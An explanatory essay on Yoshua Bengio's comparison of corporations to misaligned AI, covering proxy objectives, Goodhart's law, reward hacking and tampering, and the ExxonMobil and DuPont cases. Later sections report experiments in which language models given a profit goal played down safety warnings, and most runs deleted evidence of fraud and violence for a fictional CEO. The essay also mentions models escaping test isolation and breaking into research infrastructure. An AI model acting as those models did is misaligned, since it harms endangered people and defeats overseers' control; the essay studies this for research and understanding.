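# Yoshua Bengio's comparison of corporations to misaligned AI

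## What Bengio compares, and the argument it serves

Yoshua Bengio compared corporations to misaligned AI in a May 2023 essay. Society wants companies to supply useful goods and services without hurting anyone. Because that goal is hard to turn into an instruction a company can follow, society settles for telling companies to make as much profit as they can within the law. Some companies then find legal ways to make money that defeat the original goal. Bengio thinks a very capable AI system could treat its own instructions in the same way and do far more damage.

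Bengio is a professor of computer science at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. He has since founded LawZero, which works on a safer design for AI. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, calls him the most cited living scientist.

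The comparison depends on a broad notion of an agent. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which includes people, corporations, nations and even thermostats. An agent's objective is the result its actions aim at, such as a room at 20 degrees for a thermostat. When people care about something hard to measure, they often give the agent a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the real one. For example, a school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics counts exam marks. If the teachers respond by drilling old exam papers all year, marks rise, but pupils may not understand mathematics any better. Misalignment is the gap between what people want from an agent and what it pursues.

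Bengio likes to describe that gap with a pair of legal terms. The letter is the instruction as stated, and the spirit is the purpose behind it. If a teenager is told to be home by midnight, comes in at 11:50 and climbs out of the window at 12:30, she has obeyed the letter of the instruction but not its spirit. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, Bengio explains why the gap is so hard to close. A client cannot list every circumstance that might come up, so every contract leaves loopholes that a contractor could exploit. He told the senators that setting a goal for an AI system is very much like writing a contract. Intelligence alone does not solve the problem, because a contractor may understand perfectly well what the client meant and still deliver only what the contract requires.

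### The argument of the essay

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argues almost as if writing a proof, with definitions, hypotheses and claims. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The word "could" matters because it means the definition includes systems that may never cause such harm.

Bengio's first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines. He argues that anyone who rejects this must either believe the brain has a supernatural ingredient or deny that intelligence consists of computations that could run on other hardware. His second hypothesis is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass people because of its hardware. Copies of one system on many machines can pool what each has learned, and a computer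 can read the whole internet fairly quickly, which no person can. He concedes that evolution has given brains learning tricks that AI systems lacked when he wrote. But a brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 of the chips used to train large language models draws on the order of a million.

Three claims follow.

1. If both hypotheses hold, people could build a superintelligent AI, smarter than humans across the board, that sets goals and acts on them. Developers already know how to train goal-directed systems through reward, at some level of performance. The goals need not be sinister or even original: a system that works out its own steps toward a goal that people gave it is already setting subgoals.
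2. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Bengio imagines an AI with the task of fixing climate change. It designs a virus that decimates the human population, because its instructions were vague about harm and people were the main obstacle.
3. People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles for building a superintelligent one. All it takes beyond that knowledge is a failure of alignment, and two decades of research suggest that alignment is difficult.

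The second claim is close to true by definition, as Bengio more or less admits. If "potentially rogue" means only that a system could do catastrophic harm, then any superintelligence whose goals leave room for such harm qualifies. A skeptic can accept all three claims and stay calm, because none of them establishes how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. Bengio raises this objection himself, noting that harm is possible but not certain and that designers may learn to align these systems well enough. He answers that nobody has yet worked out how to do so, and that a slight misalignment may grow into a large harm when the AI is much more powerful than the people around it. For the latter point, he refers the reader to the example of corporations.

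Right after the definitions in his essay, Bengio offers corporations as evidence that a small error in an objective could matter a great deal.

### Corporations as machines made of people

The passage comes later, under a heading that mentions both addiction and "nefarious corporations". Bengio begins with evolution, which has given animals a drive to seek pleasure and avoid pain. The drive is a proxy for survival and reproduction, and drugs satisfy it while defeating its purpose. In the experiments behind the term "wireheading", an animal with an electrical wire in its brain presses a lever to give itself pleasure, and keeps pressing until it dies from lack of food and water. An addicted animal mostly harms itself, but Bengio worries that an AI that found such a shortcut to its reward would put keeping the reward coming ahead of the goals people had set.

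He considers corporations a closer analogy to AI. He suggests that we can view them as a special kind of artificial intelligence whose building blocks are human beings, "cogs in the machine" who may not always perceive what the whole is doing. For example, a clerk who pays invoices at a chemical company may not know what the company dumps into the river. Bengio can therefore speak of the corporation's objective as separate from the wishes of the people in it.

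The spirit of a corporation's instructions is its intended social role, which is to provide goods and services that people want and to avoid harm. It is difficult to make a company follow that role directly because nobody measures whether it did society good, whereas accountants can measure profit and courts can rule on whether it broke the law. People have therefore given corporations a more quantifiable instruction, to maximize profit while respecting the law. Bengio writes that profit works reasonably well as a proxy in a capitalist economy, although with "questionable side-effects". But it leaves out harms such as pollution, and he holds that more powerful corporations are more likely to find loopholes or to lobby for laws that suit them.

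He then argues that AI could be worse in two ways. It could be smarter than the largest corporations, and it could operate without people to carry out its actions, or without people who understand the combined effect of those actions.

How much the absence of people matters depends on what they contribute now. The inventor and computer scientist Danny Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, suggests that employees restrain companies, but less than they used to. They could once set aside a policy that made no sense or was unkind. That is getting harder because companies now build policies into software, and the person at the desk cannot solve the customer's problem even if she wants to. An AI that needed no employees would remove this discretion entirely. The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, is more doubtful about the restraint people provide. Companies pay their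 executives and directors in stock options, so the people who are supposed to restrain the company share its objective, and he thinks they often fail. If O'Reilly is right, removing the people at the top would take away less protection than Bengio's argument suggests. Losing the employees further down may matter more, because they hold fewer options and can quit or talk to a journalist.

Bengio writes that cases like these "provide us with intuitions about analogous behavior in potentially rogue AIs". They help readers picture how a capable agent pursues a proxy, finds where it diverges from the intended purpose, and does harm that nobody asked for, but they do not prove that AI will do the same. If the analogy failed, the three claims would still stand because none of them uses it as a premise, though the answer to the calm skeptic would be weaker.

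The analogy also does not cover one kind of AI failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where developers train a system on the wrong objective, from goal misgeneralization, where the objective is right but the system learns a different one. The paper illustrates misgeneralization with a video game in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. The profit example is a case of misspecification, because society gave companies the wrong objective. Even if a legislature wrote perfect instructions for companies, it would have no reason to expect the same instructions to be safe in an AI, because training might not instill them.

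### Where the comparison came from

The idea is older than Bengio's essay. Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, described governments and corporations as semi-autonomous entities that people built to serve the common good but that developed goals of their own. He predicted that thinking machines would be like that, "only more so". In his 2019 talk, Hillis went further, saying that misaligned superhuman intelligences were already here. He wondered why people worried about laws of robotics for hypothetical machines when they could try designing such laws for corporations first.

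The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was in the room, objected that after large corporations and nation states arose with industrialization, people on average became healthier and better able to achieve their own aims. She argued that the goals of corporations need not be misaligned with ours. Hillis replied that the issue was the balance of power, which technology might now be shifting toward corporations. Gopnik's objection is a good one, because anyone who draws intuitions about AI from the history of corporations has to consider the rise in living standards as well as the pollution. Bengio partly concedes this when he remarks that profit works reasonably well as a proxy. Hillis's reply moves the focus to power, which Bengio also emphasizes.

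Russell gave the idea the form that Bengio uses. In a column by John Thornhill of the Financial Times, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Russell asks readers to think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system, a machine with human components and the fixed objective of maximizing its profit. He credits Hillis with the example, but they mean different things by it. Hillis thinks a corporation's goals emerge from its workings and match its owners' wishes no better than its customers'. He wrote in 2015 that no intelligent chief executive believes that the company efficiently optimizes the benefit of its shareholders. In Russell's version, the corporation does pursue the objective that people gave it, but the objective is wrong. Bengio follows Russell, so evidence that companies do not really maximize profit would challenge Bengio's version but not Hillis's.

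Bengio was already using the comparison in 2019, in a public Facebook debate that readers later preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Summarizing Russell's position, he wrote that a powerful AI might exploit any gap in its objective, just as very powerful corporations "often act legally but immorally". He added, as his own view, that the alignment problem also applies to companies, such as those that lie to sell cigarettes or oil. LeCun replied that the law already corrects corporations. At the time, Bengio thought it reasonable to expect a solution to the alignment problem, and he did not expect such powerful AI soon.

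By 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led Bengio to cut his estimate for the arrival of superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, as he reports in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a follow-up to the May essay. His comparison with corporations changed little. In the FAQ he credits Russell's book *Human Compatible* for the fossil-fuel example and repeats that stronger corporations are better at finding loopholes and changing laws. In his Senate testimony in July 2023, he used contracts as the main illustration. O'Reilly had made a similar comparison in June, taking up the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs".

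Bengio explains the mechanism in more detail in later versions of the comparison. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he supposes that people give an AI a main goal and an approximate description of what it must not do. If the AI can easily reach the goal without violating any reading of that description, there is no problem. If that is hard, the AI has to search for a plan that satisfies both, much as a company's lawyers search for the most profitable course that the letter of the law permits. Such a search tends to turn up loopholes, and an AI smarter than the best legal team would very likely find them.

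In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues make the comparison in terms of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. For a corporation, they write, the reward is profit. Finding a legal loophole corresponds to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Influencing the legal process corresponds to reward tampering, in which a system takes control of whatever sets or measures its reward. They introduce this last case as something one "could even imagine" a corporation doing, although two years earlier Bengio had described corporate lobbying as a fact and called it a form of wireheading.

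## How pursuing profit departs from what society wanted

Profit often tracks what society wants from a company. A baker who makes a profit has turned flour and labor into bread that people value more than the ingredients, and if the bread gets worse, customers can go to the baker across the street. He therefore profits by feeding people well, as long as he pays the full cost of what he does and his customers can buy elsewhere.

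If a baker's oven fills the street with smoke, his neighbors bear a cost that never appears in his accounts. Economists call this an externality. In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Russell said that economists who talk about externalities are making essentially his point about AI: a system that optimizes an objective damages the things the objective leaves out. He considered air pollution a relatively easy case because governments can measure it and charge for it. It is very hard to put a price on the damage when a company manipulates what people want or believe.

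When a company has a monopoly, its customers can't buy elsewhere. Suppose a town's only pharmacy buys a medicine for $5 a box. It could sell one box each to 100 people at $15 and make $1,000 in profit, or to 60 people at $30 and make $1,500. At the higher price, the pharmacy makes more money and 40 people go without their medicine.

Bengio notes that monopolies and pollution cause harm until governments pass proper antitrust and environmental laws. Even then, corporations can exploit loopholes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a corporation with a large team of lawyers working on legal tax avoidance, which raises its profit without producing anything more for anyone. The AI equivalent, reward hacking, could be far worse. An AI whose goal is to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases might judge that the best way is to eliminate all life, because nothing would be left to get sick.

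It is hard to write an objective that rules out every unacceptable behavior. Bengio and colleagues recall King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then touched his food and his daughter. As with contracts, the full list would be too long, because there are exponentially many unacceptable behaviors. Just 20 yes-or-no circumstances combine in more than a million ways. The researchers conclude that people will have to settle for a low probability of disaster, as in aviation, where the standard is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI with anything like that precision.

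### Goodhart's law and a growing firm

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a story, which they admit is apocryphal, about a nail factory. The factory had a quota for the number of nails, so it made an enormous number of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, it made huge nails that were also useless.

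They also state the law in general terms, with A as the real goal and B as its proxy. At first, optimizing for B also improves A, but past a certain point A gets worse while B keeps improving.

A made-up example, not Bengio's, shows how this can happen without any change in a firm's objective. A firm sells each unit for 10 and spends q²/2 to make q units, so its profit is 10q − q²/2. Its pollution does q²/2 of harm to outsiders. If we ignore any gain to customers beyond the price they pay, the firm's value to society is its profit minus this harm, or 10q − q².

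| Units made (q) | Profit (B) | Harm to outsiders | Social value (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.5 | 4.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Profit rises until the firm makes 10 units, but social value peaks at 5. A firm too weak to make more than 5 units looks aligned, because everything it does to raise its profit also benefits society. Someone who had watched only this firm would have no reason to expect harm from a stronger one with the same objective. But the stronger firm will make 10 units, at which point it does as much harm as good. The last unit is the worst trade-off, adding 0.5 to profit and taking 9 away from social value.

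How much society loses depends on how fast the harm grows. If each unit did a constant 2 of harm, social value would peak at 32 when the firm made 8 units. The firm would still go on to make 10, which would lower social value to 30. The proxy would still be wrong, but hardly anyone would care. Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect some divergence between profit and social value, but we can't use it to predict how serious the divergence will be.

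In the 2019 debate, LeCun, who worked at Facebook, gave a real example that he meant to be reassuring. Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. LeCun considered this normal, since people correct an objective when bad side effects emerge. Russell thought the example proved his own point. In his view, Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that connects with billions of people for hours every day, and was fortunate to be able to reset it. I think they disagree less about what happened than about whether people will always notice such problems in time.

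### The amplification claim

In his last comment in that debate, Bengio answered that people may have too little warning to react in time. When the agents were "just weak humans", a bad law or a mistaken objective did limited, local damage. As organizations and tools become more powerful, he wrote, smarter agents find it easier to cheat, and each misalignment does more harm to society, potentially threatening all of it.

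In 2023, Bengio tied the harm to the gap in power or intelligence between the AI and humans. Differences among humans do not usually have such drastic results, he writes in his FAQ, because most people have comparable intellects and many weaker people can band together against a stronger one, as they do in a democracy. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead write that misalignment risks become more likely and more severe as the AI's own capabilities increase. Those capabilities, they write, come largely from the computing power used to find plans or learn to plan.

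The 2023 and 2025 versions differ when the people overseeing an AI become more capable as fast as the AI does. The gap then stays the same, so the 2023 version gives no reason to expect more harm, but the 2025 version still does. LeCun raised a similar possibility in the 2019 debate, arguing that if we can build AI systems clever enough to foil our objectives, we can also build equally powerful ones to set those objectives. Bengio replied that AI systems that learn to judge other systems tend to be biased, so optimizing against a fixed judge does not work.

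The firm in the table illustrates only the claim about cost. It does more harm at 10 units because it produces more, not because it finds new loopholes. Finding loopholes takes a different kind of strength. A multinational's hundred tax lawyers will come across schemes that a corner shop's one accountant never hears of.

### What ExxonMobil knew

Russell's favorite example is fossil-fuel corporations, which he argued in 2019 had become super-powerful and, in some relevant senses, super-intelligent. He said they had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and run a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race", losing the academic argument but winning in the real world.

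There is good evidence of what one of these companies, ExxonMobil, expected. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's scientists. They found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with observed warming. Ten of the 16 matched within the margins of error, or 10 of 12 if each graph or table is counted only once, which gives the study's headline range of 63 to 83%. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

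The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means a perfect match and zero means no better than assuming the temperature will not change. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66%.

In public, the company questioned climate science. In 2000, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 of the company's communications, including internal memos and "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of editorials. By the Columbia Journalism Review's count, 80% of the company's internal studies from those years stated that climate change is man-made, while 81% of its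 advertorials in the New York Times cast doubt on the idea.

ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion. Its spokesman told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers publicly available. The researchers are not neutral either. Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported divestment campaigns, and a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2023 study, according to Harvard's *Exxon disputed climate findings for years. Its scientists knew better* (2023). But anyone can check the projections against measured temperatures, so I would not discount that part of the research much.

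The company's defense creates a problem for Russell. Its projections, many of them published in journals, were on average about as good as those of independent academic and government scientists. ExxonMobil had the money to advertise and an interest in sowing doubt, but it did not outsmart anyone. So the case is evidence that power makes a misaligned agent more dangerous, and weaker evidence that intelligence does.

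Even the evidence about power is incomplete. A hundred small oil companies would warm the planet as much as one large company selling the same total amount of oil. Size matters here only if a large company can delay climate policy in ways small ones cannot, which a study of projections cannot measure. Demand matters too. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, pointed out in the Daily Sabah that people, industries and cities all use the company's products, so telling it to stop producing them would not solve the problem.

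A large company also attracts scrutiny that a small polluter would not. Supran and colleagues chose ExxonMobil partly because its climate research is so well documented, and journalists, legislators and prosecutors have pursued it for similar reasons. The European Parliament and both houses of the US Congress held hearings in 2019, and dozens of cities, counties and states have sued ExxonMobil and other companies. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court took up an attempt by ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy to block one such suit by the city and county of Boulder (CBS News, *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit*, 2026). The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, 2026).

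The scrutiny came late, though. The earliest internal warning dates from 1977, and journalists did not uncover the documents until 2015, almost 40 years later. New York State took the company to trial, accusing it of defrauding investors about climate risk, but the company won. On this evidence, larger companies have more power to mislead and also face more scrutiny. The delay in that scrutiny is roughly what Bengio feared in 2019 when he wrote about having too little warning.

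### Language models with a profit goal

Corporations are a limited guide to AI because people run them. Two experiments from 2026 gave language models the goal of making a profit directly.

In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So of MIT's Sloan School of Management had eight AI models act as financial assistants at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document containing an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring comment from one of the company's experts. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below a reporting threshold.

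In a third of the trials, the model was given no overall objective. In another third, it was told that its primary objective was to maximize profitability, and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious ones. In the remaining third, it was also told the costs of both mistakes. With three documents and 50 runs of every combination, there were 3,600 trials.

The plain profit objective cut the share of runs that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. When the prompt also described the costs of both mistakes, the share was 66.0%. Under the plain objective, models were 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the expert's reassurance and do nothing further. They also rated the same facts as less severe, calling the severity "low" more often than the 0.3% of cases in which they did so without the objective. More than 99% of the written reasoning acknowledged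 the risk, but the share that used the profit objective to dismiss it rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

The models varied widely around the average. OpenAI's o4-mini became 20.7 points more permissive under the plain objective, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not change. The documents were deliberately ambiguous, so a permissive answer was not necessarily wrong. When the hazard was clear, every model escalated, whatever its objective. The severity ratings are weaker evidence than the board recommendations because, as So acknowledges, a model could have taken "severity" to mean severity for the business.

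So's answer to the objection that the models were just following instructions is that a company asking for profit does not want its assistant to play down safety problems. This is another gap between the letter and the spirit of an instruction. I am less sure that profit itself is to blame. In a follow-up on four models, a profit objective raised permissive judgments by 8.3 points, but telling the model to use sound business judgment raised them by 7.2, and a "stakeholder aligned" objective raised them by 6.4. The last result narrowly missed statistical significance. Only a pure safety objective made practically no difference. Ordinary business language may be enough to produce most of the effect.

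In the other experiment, Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University told 16 models that they monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and that their primary goal was its profitability (Rivasseau 2026, *I must delete the evidence*). In the scenario, an employee finds evidence of fraud, plans to tell the authorities, and goes to meet the chief executive in the basement. He then messages a colleague that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the AI that he has taken care of the employee "permanently" and asks it to delete the man's messages.

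Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each model and classified the answers by hand. The models complied in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they reasoned explicitly about the fraud or violence before suppressing evidence of it. Seven models complied every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

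These numbers are alarming, but they are weak evidence about the effect of pursuing profit. The prompt also placed the model under the chief executive's authority and included an instruction to delete messages that could expose the firm to liability. Since Rivasseau ran no version without the profit goal, we cannot tell how much of the result comes from obedience. He also adjusted the scenario during trial runs, leaving out an outright confession of murder because it made some models refuse. The models that behaved well may have treated the scenario as a test. When he asked, GPT-5.2 answered in seven of ten runs that it was in an evaluation, although the question itself may have suggested that answer.

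More capable models mostly did not behave worse in these experiments, although the amplification claim might lead us to expect that they would. GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence every time, while the newer GPT-5.2 never did. Grok 3 deleted it ten times out of ten and Grok 4 five times, but Gemini 3 Pro, at nine out of ten, was barely better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a small preliminary test by So, the effect of the profit objective fell from about 20 points to 3 when o4-mini reasoned for longer. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents in five simulated economic scenarios, and GPT-5.4 had a lower violation rate than GPT-5.4-mini in all five.

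This is some evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which smarter systems always cheat more, though better safety training could explain it. So and Rivasseau also both showed the model the shortcut, so they tested its willingness to cheat more than its skill at finding the loopholes Bengio worries about, which nobody else has spotted. *MemeEconomy* (2026) put ten models under pressure to survive economically, and all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. Frontier models also named the harm in their reasoning far less often, and good behavior is harder to verify if models stop mentioning the harm they do.

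## How far law restrains a corporation

Society tells companies to maximize profit within the law, so the harm they do depends partly on how well the law works. Bengio grants that antitrust and environmental laws curb harm once governments pass them.

The US Clean Air Act is a good example of a law that restrains corporations. Congress strengthened it in 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency projected in a 2011 study, *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020*, that the changes would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020 alone. Its central estimate put the benefits at more than 30 times the costs, though the agency was judging a law that it enforces. About 85% of the economic benefit comes from fewer deaths linked to particles in the air, so the total depends heavily on how many people those particles kill and what value economists give to a life. The agency's estimates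 range from about three to 90 times the costs, so even the lowest favors the law.

Leo Strine, the former chief justice of Delaware, gives an older example in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He writes that the London fog visitors still expect was pollution from coal and other dirty fuels, and that it went away after environmental regulation came in. This required new rules for companies but no new objective, and they went on seeking profit.

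Bengio's doubts concern cases where the rules come too late, where breaking them is cheaper than obeying, or where companies help to write them.

### Laws that come too late

Legislators can't ban a harm they don't know about, and sometimes only the company responsible knows. Shapira and Zingales (2026) describe such a case in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, using thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont.

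In 1951 DuPont began using the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon. By the early 1960s, its chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that PFOA does not break down naturally and builds up in the body. In 1981 it tested the babies of seven employees who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

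In 1976 Congress passed a law on toxic chemicals that let companies keep using those already on the market. The EPA could not restrict such a chemical, or even require tests, without evidence of a substantial risk. Most of that evidence was in the companies' own files, and they stood to lose more by reporting it when the chemical was more profitable. In 2016, three years after DuPont had stopped using PFOA, Congress required the agency to assess old chemicals as well as new ones.

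Water systems may not have to meet the EPA's limit for PFOA in drinking water until 2031, 47 years after DuPont found the chemical in its neighbors' tap water. In May 2026 the agency proposed giving them two more years to comply, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. The EPA's page, *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026), still listed the change as a proposal in October.

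Some of this delay would have happened anyway, because it takes decades to establish what a chemical does to people. But DuPont added to it. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail.

### When a fine is worth paying

Suppose a legislature does find out in time. In the earlier example of a polluting firm, social value peaked at 5 units but profit kept rising until 10, so the legislature sets a legal limit of 5. If the firm ignores the limit and makes 10, its profit rises from 37.5 to 50, a gain of 12.5. If inspectors have a 25% chance of catching the firm and the fine is 40, the expected fine is 10, so the firm breaks the law for an expected net gain of 2.5.

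In general, a firm that cares only about profit breaks a rule when

gain > chance of being caught × penalty.

If the chance of being caught is 25%, only a fine above 50 will deter this firm. The government could instead keep the fine at 40 and hire enough inspectors to raise the chance above 31%.

Fining the firm for exactly the harm it does would not stop it from polluting. The five extra units do 37.5 of harm to outsiders and gain the firm 12.5, but with a 25% chance of being caught, a fine of 37.5 costs the firm only about 9.4 on average. And if the fine is flat, a firm that has decided to exceed the limit pays the same for making 6 units as for making 10, so it might as well make 10.

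Bengio writes that when misalignment is large, a corporation's survival becomes a "supreme objective" that may override the law. His example is companies that pollute and pay the fine, but they do this because it is profitable, not to survive.

A firm that put survival first might even be more law-abiding than one that sought only profit. Suppose a firm with assets of 500 stands to gain 12.5 by breaking the law, with a 1% chance of being caught and fined 1,000. If it put survival first, it would obey the law, because the fine would bankrupt it. Shareholders who want only profit would take the risk, because they can lose no more than the 500, or 5 on average, which is less than the gain.

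A company that pollutes and pays the fines breaks the letter of the law, which a company using loopholes obeys. The polluter treats the fines as the price of polluting, although society meant the law as a limit.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public places near its West Virginia plant. After the samples tested positive for PFOA, executives met in May to decide what to do. The medical and legal departments favored giving up the chemical, but managers thought that would put $100–200 million of annual profit at risk. An incinerator to reduce the pollution would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. DuPont neither gave up PFOA nor built the incinerator, and it went on to more than double its production of the chemical.

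Shapira and Zingales work out what each choice was worth in 1984.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from making Teflon with PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people near the plant | at least $369 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont later paid | about $100 million |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |

The incinerator was worth much more to society than it cost, but at a price of $19 million it was worth buying for DuPont only if the chance of having to pay the $100 million in penalties was above about 19%.

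The penalties look small because they came late. DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, including $670 million in 2017 to settle about 3,500 lawsuits. But Shapira and Zingales discount future payments at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on US Treasury bills at the time. At that rate, $670 million due in 33 years has a present value of about $31 million. If DuPont had owed the same dollar amount immediately, even a 2% chance of being caught would have justified the incinerator.

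Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance of getting caught must have looked lower than 19%. In 1991 the EPA offered a partial amnesty to companies that had failed to report chemical risks, and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. This is good evidence that companies were hiding many risks and seldom getting caught.

They also point to four strokes of luck that led to the large settlement. For example, the farmers who first sued found their lawyer, who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection. If each event had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time. This argument is weaker because almost any chain of events looks unlikely afterward, and someone might have exposed DuPont in another way.

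The documents also don't show that anyone at DuPont did this calculation. Shapira and Zingales say the documents contain no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm people. A memo on the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, although the memo left out key details. The case shows that polluting was probably profitable, but it doesn't prove that DuPont polluted for that reason.

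The DuPont case also differs from Bengio's example of a company that breaks the law and pays the fine. DuPont's use of PFOA was largely unregulated, and most of the money it paid went to settle private lawsuits. The EPA's penalty, for failing to disclose information, was only $16.5 million.

We can't judge from one company how common this is. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because it seemed an unlikely offender, with a good reputation to protect and enough money to clean up. They cite a 2022 survey of leading financial economists in which 47% denied that maximizing profit creates significant externalities and 30% agreed that it does. DuPont's executives from the 1980s had mostly died or retired by the time the news came out, and the press did not mention the others, although the usual view is that lawsuits or a damaged reputation will stop what regulators miss. In 2017, the year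 of the big settlement, Strine himself credited DuPont with "better-than-typical treatment" of people other than its shareholders.

### Lobbying and reward tampering

DuPont also helped shape the 1976 law that spared its chemical. A West Virginia regulator later signed an agreement with the company, then went to work for the consultants DuPont hired to carry it out.

Bengio compares lobbying to reward tampering. An AI system that could change the program that scores it, or the stored score, could get a top score without doing the task. In his view, a company does the equivalent when it gets governments to pass laws that raise its profits without adding value to society.

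The parallel is loose, because a company that wins a tax cut has changed the rules under which it earns profit, but it still has to sell something, and its accountants still count what it really earned. False accounts are much closer to reward tampering. Strine describes how the energy company Enron set up separate entities, funded almost entirely with its own stock, that supposedly took liabilities off its books. This made the company look healthier than it was. AI agents have also gone outside the bounds of a test while trying to pass it. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them and broke into the company's own research infrastructure. OpenAI called this an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve cybersecurity evaluations.

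DuPont also tampered with a measure, but of safety rather than profit. It had set its own limit of 1 part per billion for PFOA in the community's water. When tests exceeded that limit, DuPont raised it to 150 parts per billion and switched to an outside laboratory whose raw results were half as high.

Still, lobbying has something in common with reward tampering. The law is part of the instructions society gives companies, so a company that changes the law changes its own instructions. But it can't do so alone, because legislators have to agree and other companies may want something else.

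It is usually impossible to measure what a company gains from lobbying, but a 2004 US law gave researchers a rare chance to do so. The law temporarily let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of just over 5% instead of 35%, according to the radio station KALW (2012). Companies had to disclose how much they brought back. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz found that companies that lobbied for the tax holiday gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009). Mazza told the newspaper that nobody knows whether such returns are normal.

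Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, studied the same tax break and got a much lower figure. They object that the earlier study divided the companies' tax savings by their lobbying costs. A company with a lot of money abroad will save more tax and lobby harder, so its savings don't show how much the lobbying achieved.

To get around this, Chen and colleagues look at the member of Congress to whom each company had given the most money. Conservative members tend to favor tax cuts anyway, so a company with a conservative ally has less need to lobby. They use this difference to separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of having money abroad. They estimate that the typical company saved about $32 in tax for each extra dollar of lobbying, and regard even this as an upper bound. The method works only if the ally's politics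 affect a company's tax savings through lobbying alone, which is hard to be sure of.

Both studies examine a campaign that succeeded, but companies must also spend money on campaigns that fail. The timing was also lucky, because Congress was about to save some $50 billion by repealing an export subsidy that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal, and lobbyists competed over how to use the money. Before that, a corporate tax break had little chance. If a dollar of lobbying reliably brought in $32, companies would probably spend far more on it than they do.

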